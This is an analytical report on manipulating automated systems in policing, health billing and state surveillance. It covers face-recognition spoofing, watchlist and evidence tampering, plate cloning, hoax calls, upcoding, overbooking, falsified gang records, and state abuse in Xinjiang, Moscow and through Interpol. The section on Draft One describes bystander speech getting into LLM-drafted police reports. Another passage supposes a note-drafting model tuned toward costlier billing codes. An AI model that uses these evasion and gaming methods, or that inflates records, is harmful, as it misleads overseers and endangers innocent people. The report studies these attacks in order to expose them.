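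No police force could use these thresholds on a street, because a 1% false match rate with a watchlist of 4,000 would match every passer-by with about 40 people. The experiment also used photographs on a laptop screen instead of living people. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that using real people would not change their main conclusions, but their tests of software designed to reject fake faces give reason to doubt this. These detectors are supposed to catch photographs on a screen, but they accepted about 90% to 95% of the frames with no ghost in them. The experiment shows that a reflection can cause errors in open models, but it is weak evidence that anyone could impersonate a chosen person to a police camera.

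### Changing the list or the picture

An attacker who can edit the watchlist doesn't need glass or patterned screens. An officer could add his former girlfriend, for example. The system would correctly identify her and alert his colleagues to her location, and the force would count this as a correct alert in its statistics. In Western Australia, a superintendent or someone more senior had to approve each deployment and consider which categories of people to include, but one extra name among 4,000 might easily go unnoticed.

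Swapping an enrolled photograph can hide one person and expose another. If someone replaces the picture in a wanted man's file with a picture of his business rival, the face recognition system will no longer match the wanted man. When the rival walks past a camera, the system will give him a high match score, and an officer who compares him with the picture will confirm the match. Checking his face again would not reveal the mistake, but checking his fingerprints or driving licence would.

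A morph, a digital blend of two people's photographs, may let an outsider do something similar. British police already search passport pictures, which applicants supply themselves. If a burglar's friend obtained a passport using a blend of both their faces, a search for the burglar might return the friend's name.

For comparison, Fitzsimmons and Czajka used free software to make 100 morphs, each a blend of two people's faces. At the looser threshold, one older model matched 29.5% of the morphs to both people, while the other four matched 5% or fewer. Fitzsimmons and Czajka also trained four morph detectors, of which two caught every morph, one missed 40% and one missed them all. A passport office that bought a detector would need to test it on morphs made by several methods.

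An outsider can also submit a fabricated image as evidence. For example, a man could use an image generator to put his neighbour's face on a thief in a still from a doorbell camera, then give the image to police. A face recognition search would return the neighbour's name with a high score because the image shows his face, and more accurate software would make this result more reliable.

A detective might then treat the match as confirmation of the picture, although it adds no evidence that the neighbour was there. Eurasia Review warns of a similar mistake with lineups. If software picks an innocent lookalike and a witness then chooses him from a lineup, the witness's choice is not independent evidence against him. Police have already made wrongful arrests after accidental false matches, so a deliberate forgery would have a fair chance of doing harm. The best evidence against the forgery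 would be the original recording, if the doorbell company still had it.

### Number plates and gunshots

A plate reader finds a number plate in an image, converts it to text and checks that text against a list of wanted vehicles. A driver can change what the camera sees. Carscoops, a motoring site, has reported on a sticker that fools police plate cameras and warned that a Florida driver could still be jailed for using it.

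Such a sticker helps a driver evade the camera, but a driver can also implicate someone else by copying the plate of a similar car. This requires no knowledge of the software, and a plate, unlike a face, is meant for everyone to read. The camera reads the copied plate correctly, and the system links the journey to the wrong owner, so a better text reader would not help. A photograph showing a different dent, driver or wheel might clear the owner, as might a second camera's record of the same plate 200 kilometres away ten minutes later.

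Gunshot detectors use microphones spread over a neighbourhood. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so if one microphone picks up a bang a second before another, the source is about 343 metres closer to the first. The software combines several of these time differences to calculate a location, and a classifier judges whether the sound was a shot.

An outsider can play any loud noise near a gunshot detection system's microphones. If he plays a recorded gunshot through a powerful loudspeaker, the sound reaches the microphones with the same delays as a real shot from that spot. The system will therefore locate the source correctly, and only the sound quality can reveal that it was a recording. A person who listens to the clip before sending a patrol may notice a poor recording, but might accept a good one rather than risk ignoring a shooting.

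Using an adversarial example to make the classifier ignore a real shot would be harder, because the added sound would have to work at several microphones at once, each with its own echoes and background noise. Fireworks are a simpler source of confusion.

### Reports written from body-camera recordings

Some American police now use language models to draft their reports from body-camera recordings. One such product, Axon's Draft One, uses all the sounds and radio chatter that the microphone picks up, according to the Associated Press (2024). Anyone within earshot of an officer can therefore add material to the draft.

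A case from Utah shows how this can happen by accident. According to FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, a Heber City police report included a statement that an officer had turned into a frog. A sergeant explained that the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeated this account and dated the report to December 2025.

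The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) gives a different account. Heber City's police chief described the report to the city council in late October, before his department's trial began. He had heard about it from his son-in-law, an officer in West Jordan, another Utah city, and he thought the film was *Harry Potter*. It is unlikely that two Utah police reports described an officer turning into a frog within a few weeks of each other, so the West Jordan version is probably closer to the truth. All the accounts come from police officers, who agree that film dialogue got into a draft.

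The software presented what a voice on the television said as something that had happened to the officer, and someone could exploit this weakness. At a domestic dispute, a hostile neighbour might say within range of the microphone that the husband had picked up a knife. A careful officer would write that a neighbour said so, but the software's draft might state that the husband picked up a knife. The frog report doesn't show how often this would work, or whether a model would obey an instruction spoken aloud.

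An officer reviewing a draft report is more likely to notice an absurd error, such as a frog, than a plausible one, such as a knife. Draft One inserts prompts that the officer has to edit or delete before continuing, and it has an optional setting that adds obvious errors to check that the officer is reading. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, used that setting in its trial, but found the time savings disappointing and dropped the product. Heber City had the setting switched off, and the police chief did not know it existed.

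Draft One records who used it, when and with what evidence, but it does not keep the original draft, so a defence lawyer can't check whether the software or the officer introduced a false statement. The recording can still settle what somebody said. David Ferguson, who heads an association of Utah defence lawyers, told The Park Record that lawyers would have to check the footage in more and more cases, adding to public defenders' workload. He also worries that officers will come to remember the software's account as their own and repeat it in court.

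Code Four, the other product that Heber City tried, analyses video as well as sound. That might help it recognise that the frog was on a television, but it also means an outsider could manipulate the pictures too.

### False tips and hoax calls

A false tip can determine what police software does next, and sending one requires no access to police computers because police invite the public to send them information. Western Australia's watchlist could include missing persons, so a stalker who reported a woman missing might get police cameras to look for her. The cameras would be working properly, and her safety would depend on whether the officers who found her told the stalker where she was.

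False reports can also affect software that predicts where crime will happen. As Ferris and Lyall explain, "hotspot" systems use past crime data to decide where to send patrols, which can lead to identity checks, searches and arrests. A simple version might rank streets by burglaries reported in the last three months. If Station Road has 14 and Mill Lane has 11, four false reports of burglaries on Mill Lane would put it at the top with 15. Officers sent there would probably record other offences, and if the system counts those too, Mill Lane could stay near the top after the false reports are too old to count.

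Other systems rely on features of the place, such as street lighting, bars and metro stations. Callers cannot change these features, so the systems are much harder to manipulate from outside, although Ferris and Lyall object that they raise similar problems of discrimination.

A hoax emergency call is faster and can be more dangerous. In swatting, the caller reports something like a hostage-taking at the victim's address so that armed police rush there. The operator cannot safely ignore the call, and the officers arrive expecting violence.

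AI can make such hoax calls easier to repeat and harder to trace. A synthetic voice hides the caller's own and lets one person pose as several witnesses, whose calls about the same address would seem to corroborate each other. A language model can supply consistent answers to the operator's questions. Detecting synthetic speech would help only in part, because a hoaxer can still use his own voice, and a person who cannot speak may need a synthetic one.

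Some police forces also use software to flag crime reports as possibly false, according to Ferris and Lyall. This might stop some hoaxes, but a wrong flag could lead police to dismiss a real victim. An abuser who learned what makes a report look false could try to discredit his victim's reports, for example by sending police several clumsy fake reports in her name.

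## How do people inside the institutions game the inputs?

The best-documented manipulation of automated decision systems is done without hacking, by people who enter data as part of their jobs. Doctors, jail booking officers and patrol officers often stand to gain from what the software does with their entries. The software turns an entry into a score or recommendation, and whoever reads it may not realise how much it depends on the judgement of one person with a stake in the result.

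### Billing codes

American doctors bill insurers by submitting codes for a patient's conditions and treatment. Insurers process billions of these claims a year and increasingly use machine learning to look for fraud. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) argues that doctors already adjust the codes they submit to get the results they want, and that the same incentives could come to reward more sophisticated attacks.

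Their main example is upcoding, or billing for a related but more expensive service than the one the doctor performed. They call the practice rampant and put medical fraud of all kinds, not just upcoding, at $250 billion.

A doctor can also improve the odds of payment without entering anything false. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors on its website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the combination. It recommended billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. The patient may then get care that the insurer would otherwise have refused to cover. Finlayson and colleagues place this in a grey zone between fraud and good practice. It still counts as gaming, since the doctor leaves out a true code to influence the decision.

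A billing department submits claims every day and learns which ones the insurer rejects, so software could search for such combinations automatically. Suppose an insurer flags any doctor who bills more than 40% of visits at the highest rate. A doctor with 1,000 visits a year, of which 250 justify that rate, could upcode another 150 without being flagged. At an extra $50 each, that would bring in $7,500. A billing company that worked out the threshold could do this for every doctor it served.

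The wording of notes can matter too. In a hypothetical example in the article, replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" with "alcohol dependence" changes a patient's estimated risk of opioid abuse from high to low. A doctor might choose such wording out of kindness if she were certain that a patient in severe pain needed a drug the insurer's software would refuse. Patients whose doctors did not know the right words would not get this help, much as honest patients lose out in the models of strategic classification.

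Finlayson and colleagues expect each new check to lead to new ways of cheating. If an insurer required a photograph of a mole before paying for its removal, and ran the photograph through a melanoma classifier, a fraudulent clinic could submit a photograph of someone else's mole or an adversarial example. It could also rotate the camera, because some classifiers give a different result when an image is turned to a particular angle, and dermatologists have no rule for how to hold a camera.

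In 2019 the authors knew of no such high-tech attack in health care. The billing evidence therefore shows only a motive and a habit of cheating, and cheats may have little reason to learn optimisation while ordinary upcoding still works. The authors propose storing a hash of the original data as a safeguard, but this would not expose upcoding, because an upcoded claim is false from the start.

Many American hospitals now use language models to draft clinical notes. Such a tool could distort records without any doctor deciding to cheat. If its developer tuned it towards notes that insurers pay in full, it might learn to mention every complication that supports a more expensive billing code, and the doctor signing the note would see only that it was thorough. Higher bills alone would not prove this, because an accurate tool could also raise bills by including conditions that rushed doctors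 treated but left out of their notes.

Insurers have the opposite incentive, and they control the rule their software applies to claims. An insurer that wanted to pay less could lower the threshold for rejecting a claim, without falsifying anything about the patient. It could fairly argue that widespread upcoding obliges it to check claims, and that paying false ones raises everybody's premiums, but this justifies only rejections that pick out false claims. In the metabolic syndrome example, the code was true but likely to lead to a refusal. A patient refused on such grounds would have trouble telling whether the insurer was checking for fraud or saving money.

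### Booking charges

When San Francisco police bring someone to jail, an officer tells the booking deputy which charges to record. The officer has wide discretion and, according to *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (Lum, Boudin and Price, 2020), virtually no oversight. An officer who has found one illegal gun could book the suspect for three, or in an extreme case for murder. That example comes from one co-author's experience as a public defender. The paper's term for booking people on more serious charges than the facts warrant is "overbooking".

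The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the risk score used in San Francisco, relies on the officer's charges because it has to be ready within 24 hours, and prosecutors take about 48 to review those charges. The deadline is short because the PSA is meant to get low-risk people out of jail quickly.

Those charges affect how the PSA's two numerical scores are used, but not the scores themselves. In San Francisco's version, certain charges, including robbery, carjacking and felony domestic violence, automatically produced the recommendation "Release Not Recommended". Less serious ones, such as arson or misdemeanour stalking, raised the recommendation by one level. A violent charge could also contribute to the tool's violence flag, which separately affected the result.

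For example, a defendant with a score of 2 for missing court and 3 for new crime would normally get the lowest level of supervision, which meant release with reminders of court dates. If the officer added a robbery charge, the same defendant would get the strictest recommendation, even though both scores stayed the same.

The researchers collected PSA forms that the public defender's office had saved between mid-2016 and mid-2017, and matched 1,916 of them to court records. They wrote code to reproduce the tool, and its final recommendation matched the original form in 97.4% of cases. They then ran the code twice for each defendant, once with the booking charges and once with only the charges that ended in a conviction. The results cover the 88.3% of cases in which the courts had settled every charge.

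| Part of the assessment | With booking charges | With conviction charges only |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic "Release Not Recommended" | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| Raised by one level | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| Violence flag | 20.2% | 9.3% |

In 27.4% of cases, the booking charges led to a stricter final recommendation than the conviction charges would have. The figure was almost the same for Black defendants (27.2%) and others (27.5%). But charges that did not lead to conviction triggered an automatic recommendation against release more often for Black defendants (24.5%) than for others (18.1%). This made less difference to the final result for Black defendants because more of them were already at or near the strictest level. The judge sees each part of the assessment, so the extra automatic recommendations might still influence the decision.

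The 27.4% figure depends on treating convictions as an accurate record of what defendants did. Some guilty people are acquitted, which would make an officer's correct charge look inflated. The researchers also ignored guilty pleas in a defendant's other cases, even when one deal covered them all. When they removed defendants who had pleaded guilty only in another case, the effect was smaller but still there. Other errors can hide inflated charges. A high initial charge can become the starting point for plea bargaining, and people held in jail are more likely to plead guilty, so an inflated charge may end in a conviction that seems to justify it.

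The sample was also small and came from the clients of one public defender's office, where co-author Boudin worked. By the time the paper appeared, he was the city's newly elected district attorney, according to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2020), where the other two authors worked. The calculation is mechanical, so the authors' sympathies matter less than the choice of convictions as the benchmark.

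The study is good evidence that charges which later fail can change a recommendation, but it cannot show that officers chose them for that purpose, because it has no data on their motives. An officer making an arrest knows less than a court does a year later, and may book someone for robbery because a witness described one. Some officers may also overcharge for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as to pressure a suspect to plead guilty. The study also has no data on what judges decided, and it mentions gaming only as a possibility.

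Lum and colleagues suggest how to look for this manipulation. A city could track how often officers choose the more serious of two similar charges, and whether particular officers' charges keep failing. Comparing charges from before and after the tool's introduction would be more informative, because a habit that began years earlier can't be an attempt to manipulate the tool. Lum and colleagues also considered having a defence representative challenge weak charges before the tool runs, but the police report usually isn't written by then, so the representative would have little to challenge them with.

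An inflated charge may look more credible after passing through the tool. A judge knows that an officer's charge sheet is an accusation, but "Release Not Recommended" looks like a statistical finding about the defendant. In these cases, it came from a policy rule written into the tool. The researchers point out that such charges do not necessarily predict missed hearings or new crimes. The PSA's developer has since turned these automatic rules into optional guidance, but jurisdictions did not have to adopt the change, and San Francisco was still using the old version when the paper came out.

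### Gang cards

Prosecutors in Los Angeles accused police officers of deliberately falsifying field interview cards, which officers fill out after stopping someone. Officers could write on the card that the person belonged to a gang, and the department entered this information in CalGang, a database open to police throughout California. CalGang stores records but does not make decisions. Activists say its labels can stay with people for life and make it harder to find work and housing.

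Officers in the Metropolitan Division, an elite unit of the Los Angeles police, had a reason to report gang members. A daily sheet counted their work in 16 categories, including interviews with gang members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD's data-driven culture under scrutiny amid scandal over fake gang identifications* (2020). The division made up about 4% of the force but issued more than 20% of the force's interview cards over 18 months. Some of that gap is expected because the division concentrated on guns and gangs.

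The practice came to light after the police sent a letter in early 2019 to a mother in the Van Nuys neighbourhood, saying that officers had identified her son as a gang member. She complained at a police station, a supervisor watched the body-camera footage, and the department removed her son from the database. Investigators then compared other cards with video, but they could not do this for most older cards because the division had received cameras only around June 2018.

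In 2020 prosecutors charged six officers. They accused Braxton Shaw of falsifying the cards of 43 people who had denied being gang members or had never said they were. They accused Michael Coblentz of falsifying seven cards and Nicolas Martinez of falsifying two. Prosecutors also accused all three of filing cards on gang members who did not exist.

Most of the cases collapsed. In February 2022 Judge Michael Pastor dismissed the charges against the other three officers, who had written that people were "self-admitted" gang members although the videos recorded no admission. He found that the department had never clearly defined the term, and that its policies let officers count tattoos and behaviour as an admission. The Los Angeles Times' *Cases against LAPD officers accused of making false gang claims fall apart* (2022) reports that he attributed any dereliction to people higher up in the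 department. Prosecutors declined to charge another 25 officers. They concluded that 19 had not known about any false entries, and for the other six they cited evidence that supervisors had "taught and condoned" the practice.

Prosecutors dropped the case against Coblentz and Martinez in April 2022. Shaw pleaded no contest in July 2024 to six felony counts of filing a false police report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD officer pleads no contest to falsely identifying people as gang members* (2024). A judge sentenced him to two years' probation and 250 hours of community service, and he gave up his police certification. MyNewsLA reports that an appeals court later overturned a finding of factual innocence for the three officers Pastor had cleared. The appeals judges did not question his dismissal of the charges, and they shared his concern that senior officials had escaped similar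 scrutiny for a badly written policy.

The criminal cases therefore produced one conviction and good evidence that the department's rules made false labels easy to write and hard to punish. California's attorney general also barred police across the state from using the department's CalGang records, and the department stopped adding to them. By December 2020 a judge had dismissed 15 criminal cases involving the accused officers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge dismisses 15 cases involving LAPD officers implicated in gang-framing scandal* (2020). In 2021 the department told officers to state the specific facts behind any opinion they recorded that someone belonged to a gang.

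If the officers were trying to improve their productivity figures, they set out to game the system that measured their own work, and would have needed no grudge against the people they labelled. Two officers who were never charged alleged in lawsuits that commanders enforced what amounted to quotas for identifying and arresting gang members. A police spokesman said the count was only one measure of productivity and gave nobody the right to make things up.

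A false gang label could also have raised a person's score in Operation LASER, the same police force's programme for ranking people it considered likely to commit violence. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), analysts read arrest reports and interview cards every day and selected people for scoring. Gang membership added 5 points, as much as being on parole or probation. Each police area kept a list of at least 12 people with the highest scores, and officers received bulletins with the listed people's photographs, addresses and vehicles.

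Suppose a man on probation with one recent arrest for a violent crime had 10 points, and the twelfth person on the local list had 13. A false gang label would have raised his total to 15 and put him on the list. The bulletin carried a warning that it did not by itself justify a stop, but its purpose was to give officers a list of people to seek out.

No account of the scandal links a falsified card to a LASER score, and there was limited opportunity for one to affect a score. The counts against Shaw involved reports from March 2018 to February 2019, but the department told its areas to stop entering data in the LASER database after a meeting in July 2018. Van Nuys had not yet started using the programme. Analysts were also looking for violence and guns, so a card that mentioned only a gang might not have led them to score anyone.

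### Crime records and predictive tools

Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, looked for the same problem across whole police departments. They use "dirty data" to mean records shaped by corrupt, biased or unlawful policing. The term covers planted evidence, false reports and crime statistics that police have manipulated.

In a survey of retired New York police officers ranked captain or above, over a hundred said that pressure to show falling crime had led some commanders to distort crime figures. Commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints, which kept recorded serious crime low. Some officers falsified records or planted drugs on innocent people to meet quotas for arrests and summonses.

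Suppressing crime reports and inventing arrests would mislead a predictive tool in opposite directions. Suppose that two precincts each have 100 burglaries a year and one commander persuades 30 victims not to report them. A tool that ranks precincts by reported burglaries would send extra patrols to the other precinct, and the commander would appear to have reduced crime. A tool that counts drug arrests would send more officers to the places where their colleagues had invented arrests. Those officers would not be able to tell from the map that a quota had helped to produce the prediction.

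Richardson and colleagues looked for places where such records might have reached predictive software. They identified 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed these tools around the time official investigations or court settlements documented police misconduct, then compared the dates of the misconduct with public information about the tools. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to train or inform the software. The evidence for the other four was inconclusive.

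The researchers make clear that dirty data being available to a system doesn't mean the system used it. They found strong evidence that Chicago's system had used such data and thought it extremely likely that New Orleans' had, but secrecy about the tools often prevented them from tracing a bad record to a prediction. They also chose places with a history of misconduct, so nine out of 13 doesn't show how common the problem is elsewhere. Richardson acknowledges the limited sample in *Predictive policing is tainted by 'dirty data,' study finds* (2019), but argues that the same policing practices exist in other places.

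Los Angeles police wrongly recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. The error emerged only in 2015, after the force had begun working with PredPol, a company that predicts where crime will happen. Richardson and colleagues found no evidence to confirm that PredPol's software had used those records.

PredPol tried to reduce the influence of officers' discretion by leaving out drug offences and traffic citations and relying on the type, time and place of reported crimes. This would exclude cases in which officers planted drugs, but it would not help when a commander talks a victim out of reporting a burglary or an officer records a serious assault as a minor one. Researchers found no evidence that any vendor independently checked the police records it received.

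Some researchers think better statistics can solve the problem. One of them, Jeffrey Brantingham, argues for detecting and correcting biases in police data rather than rejecting the data outright. That is reasonable if an error has a known pattern, as when a precinct always records one offence under the wrong code. Deliberate manipulation is harder to correct because the people responsible have a reason to hide the pattern, and a burglary that nobody recorded leaves no entry to fix. Victim surveys can show how much crime goes unreported in a country or a city, but they rarely include enough people to correct the figures for one street.

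Reforming a police department does not correct its old records. Court settlements usually order a force to stop an unlawful practice, but Richardson and colleagues found that they do little or nothing about the data the practice has already produced. A department can therefore retrain its officers, satisfy the court and still buy software trained on records from the years when they were breaking the law.

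## How have states turned these systems against chosen people?

Governments that turn these systems on people usually care whom they target, whereas an officer who invents gang members to improve his figures may not care whom he names. Governments have used three methods: aiming their own systems at opponents, feeding false data into systems they share with other countries, and hacking into people's computers, directly or through a contractor, to plant evidence.

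### Xinjiang's police platform

Since late 2016 the Chinese government has detained Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang, in the north-west of the country. By 2019, credible estimates put up to a million people in "political education" camps. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data on residents and picks out people for officials to investigate. Much of what outsiders know about its rules comes from Human Rights Watch's 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The organisation obtained a copy of the app that officials use to communicate with the platform and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it.

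The platform collects data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity records and officials who visit people at home. Much of it appears to run on simple if-then rules. For example, if someone other than the registered owner buys petrol for a car, the system prompts an officer to find out why. It also flags people who use more electricity than normal, carry a phone registered to someone else, stay abroad "too long" or leave their registered area without permission. The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. People can also come under suspicion because a relative has a new phone number.

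When the platform flags someone, it sends an officer what the app calls an investigative mission. If the flag is for unusual electricity use, the officer receives the meter reading, questions the resident and picks a reason from a menu that includes renovation, new appliances and "no explanation". The officer then records whether the police should investigate in depth. At checkpoints, the system recognises people by their face, identity card or phone. The app's code lists three possible responses: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

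A former resident whom Human Rights Watch calls Inzhu said officials found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He told them it came preinstalled on phones sold abroad, and she sent him the receipt they asked for. Shortly afterwards the authorities took him to a camp. Another former resident, called Alim, said he set off an alarm when he walked into a shopping mall a week after police released him from detention. Officers advised him to stay out of public places and told him they updated the list every day.

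Most of the rules don't mention ethnicity or religion, although the app treats donations to mosques and unauthorised preaching as suspicious. The targeting probably came mostly from where the government built the platform and what officials did with the results. Official documents stated that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". A rule that flagged only 1% of the region's 13 million Turkic Muslims would have given officials 130,000 names to consider.

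The Chinese government says it is fighting separatism, terrorism and extremism. Xinjiang has suffered deadly violence, including the bombing of a market in its capital in 2014, and the government claimed in a white paper that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists between that year and March 2019. Some of the app's targets fit this purpose, such as violent videos and the families of suicide bombers. But Human Rights Watch found that many, if not most, of the flagged behaviours had no clear connection with terrorism, and many were not crimes under Chinese law.

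The investigators analysed a November 2017 version of the app, without a login or access to the central system. The app's code shows what officials could record and order. The evidence that flags led to detention comes from interviews, which can't show how often that happened or whether the platform still works the same way.

### Moscow's cameras

Xinjiang's platform searches a whole population for suspects. Police in Moscow have more often started with a protester and used cameras to find them.

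On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. Police found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel and had his name and address within two days of their first report. On 30 August they arrested him in the metro. He said officers told him the face recognition cameras had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for not notifying the authorities of a solo demonstration with a "quickly (de)assembled object". The figure counted as such an object because it had a prop.

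In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. It awarded him €9,800 in damages, plus costs.

The Russian government argued that Glukhin committed an offence and that the police acted lawfully. It cited a decree on transport security, which requires metro stations to have cameras that can identify "target persons". It had the chance to rebut the claim that police used face recognition on him but did not comment, and Russian law did not require police to keep a record of such use. The judges inferred that police had used it, because nothing else explained how quickly they found him and the decree provided for such cameras.

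The judges objected to using a method as intrusive as face recognition on a peaceful protester over a minor offence. They did not decide whether police may ever use it, and they accepted that the fight against organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern methods of identification. They also had strong doubts about Russian law, which put no limits on whom police could look for or why. The ruling could do little for other protesters, because Russia had stopped communicating with the court in March 2022 and left the European Convention on Human Rights that September.

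Glukhin's case was one of many. Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*, from March 2023, reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, mostly in 2021. In Reuters' data on the cases, about 90% of 153 appeals against guilty outcomes failed.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian police began to stop people before they could protest. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and all but one understood from officers that face recognition had flagged them. Police held them for between 10 minutes and 18 hours and charged none of them. One of them, a bank employee named Andrey Chernyshov, had held up an anti-war poster in May 2022, and police had detained him at least five times by September. OVD-Info's *Stalker state* reports at least 595 known uses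 of face recognition against dissenters, 141 of them preventive. The Kremlin referred Reuters' questions to the mayor's office, which did not reply.

More recently, police have reportedly used the cameras against men who contest their conscription in court. In The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025), the head of a rights group says police detained a 19-year-old client in the metro and took him to a conscription centre, where about 20 others were reportedly in the same position. He says enlistment offices flag a man's data when he files his challenge. If so, men become targets by going to court, though the account comes from one organisation.

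In 2025, arrests at Russian protests fell to about a third of the previous year's number, according to OVD-Info's *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026). The group does not think repression has eased, because the average sentence in political cases has grown longer. Preventive detention may have helped reduce arrests, since people who expect the metro's facial recognition system to identify them may stay at home.

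### Immigration enforcement in the United States

The American disputes are partly about whether the government is targeting a chosen group for its views or origins, or just enforcing immigration law.

In June 2025, 404 Media revealed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers were using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face with government photographs and returns a name and other details. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, later said ICE officials had called a match definitive and had said an officer could disregard a birth certificate showing American citizenship. The Department of Homeland Security says the app is a lawful way to check identity and immigration status, uses a high threshold for matches, and searches only limited immigration records.

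A high threshold addresses only part of Thompson's complaint, because a correct match can still lead to an out-of-date record, such as one for someone who has since become a citizen. An officer who disregards a birth certificate or passport might be ignoring the only evidence that the record is wrong.

The other dispute is about speech. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that a visa is a privilege and that the United States did not have to admit supporters of terrorism. Labour unions sued in October, saying the screening punished lawful opinions and frightened their members into silence.

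In a separate case, a federal judge in Boston ruled in September 2025 that officials had unlawfully targeted non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech. The government denied having any such policy. The ruling was about how officials chose whom to deport, so it is weak evidence of how much the software contributed.

### When the operator is the adversary

Security engineers normally try to protect a system's owner from everyone else. When a government uses its own system against its opponents, the attacker is the owner, which already has the access it needs and can use the system as it was built.

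Xinjiang's app even has controls that a security auditor would look for. Officials need a superior's approval to open someone's full profile. The app logs an officer's location with each submission, and supervisors can monitor and score their staff. These controls might stop a policeman from looking up his former wife. They also help the government check that its officials are carrying out orders.

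Most technical defences do not protect people from the state that runs the system. A digital signature on a watchlist would confirm that the ministry had added the protester's name. Training a face recognition model to resist adversarial patterns would make it harder for her to hide. Better accuracy would not have helped Glukhin because, by his account, the cameras recognised him correctly. Strong encryption could keep out the researchers and journalists who might expose the abuse.

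Engineers could build in a limit, such as software that blocks a face search until a judge approves it. The operator could remove this limit unless someone independent controlled it and the government respected that person's independence. The judges in Glukhin's case looked for legal limits of this kind, including authorisation, supervision and remedies, and the Russian government pointed to none. Human Rights Watch found no formal way for people in Xinjiang even to learn what information the platform held on them.

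### False accusations through Interpol

A government can pursue exiles beyond the range of its own cameras through Interpol, which connects the police of 196 countries. A member country can ask Interpol to publish a red notice, a request to police worldwide to locate and provisionally arrest someone pending extradition. It can also send a similar request, called a diffusion, to countries of its choice.

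A Red Notice is not an arrest warrant. INTERPOL's *Red Notices* explains that each country decides what legal value a notice has and whether its officers may arrest on it. Many people discover the notice at an airport or during a police check. An officer who sees the alert knows that another state wants the person for, say, fraud, but cannot easily judge whether the fraud happened. A court might not examine the accusation until the person is in custody.

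Interpol's constitution forbids it from taking part in activities of a "political, military, religious or racial character". A task force of lawyers, police officers and other specialists reviews requests. It uses software that flags possible problems, and it considers information about the country and the person, which might include whether another country has recognised the person as a refugee. Afterwards, anyone can complain free of charge to an independent body, the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files.

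This screening comes too late to stop some requests from circulating. According to Interpol's *Compliance and review*, members cannot see a red notice until the task force has approved it, but a diffusion for a wanted person reaches the chosen countries by email before the review is complete. The email carries a warning that Interpol has not authorised the request. If the task force then rejects it, Interpol asks the recipients to update their own databases but relies on them to do so.

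In January 2026 the BBC and the French investigative outlet Disclose published findings from thousands of leaked Interpol documents. Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world’s most repressive regimes* reports that about 86,000 red notices were in circulation, fewer than 10% of them public. Russia had the most in September 2024, with 4,817, followed by Peru with 4,457 and Tajikistan with 3,493, according to JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents*.

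The charges usually look ordinary. Russia accused Eugene Lavrenchuk, a Ukrainian theatre director who had criticised Vladimir Putin, of fraud at a Moscow theatre he once ran. Italian police detained him because of a Russian diffusion in December 2021, as he was about to fly home from Naples. He spent 35 days in jail and another two months under house arrest, according to Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*. Interpol eventually judged the case political and removed his name.

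Belarus found weaker checks in Interpol's stolen vehicle file. In August 2024 police at the border between Albania and Greece arrested the opposition figure Veronika Tsepkalo and seized her car, which somebody had falsely reported to Interpol as stolen. Nearly two months after the ruse came to light, Interpol removed 83 vehicles linked to Belarus from the file. Of these cases, this is probably the closest to record tampering, because the false entry described a car and nobody had to accuse Tsepkalo of anything.

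Russian police have also used Interpol's messaging system, through which they can get information without a notice. In February 2023 they asked colleagues in Germany and Armenia for whatever their registers held on Armen Aramyan, without mentioning that he was an exiled journalist. German police declined to tell Disclose how they had responded. Turkey supplied detailed information about two opponents of Putin, and one exchange took place while Interpol was supposed to be monitoring Russia's messages.

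The number of abusive notices is hard to estimate. The commission received 2,586 admissible requests in 2024, up from 975 in 2017, according to Red Notice Law Journal's *INTERPOL's CCF Annual Activity Report for 2024* (2026). That could mean more abuse, more awareness of the commission, or both. Close to half of the 194 Russian files that the commission reviewed in 2024 broke Interpol's rules. Those files amounted to less than 1% of the 10,057 Russian red notices and diffusions in circulation that September. The true share of abusive notices could be much higher than 1%, since people can't complain about a notice they have never heard of, and some can't afford a lawyer. But the rate among reviewed files can't be applied to all Russian notices, because people with a political case have more reason to complain.

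Interpol's checks stop some abuse. Between January and April 2024, Interpol blocked 14 Russian requests, seven of them against the prosecutor and judges of the International Criminal Court, which had issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. That year its task force identified 2,462 notices and diffusions that broke the rules, though some had already circulated. Interpol can also point to successes such as the arrests of the war criminals Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić.

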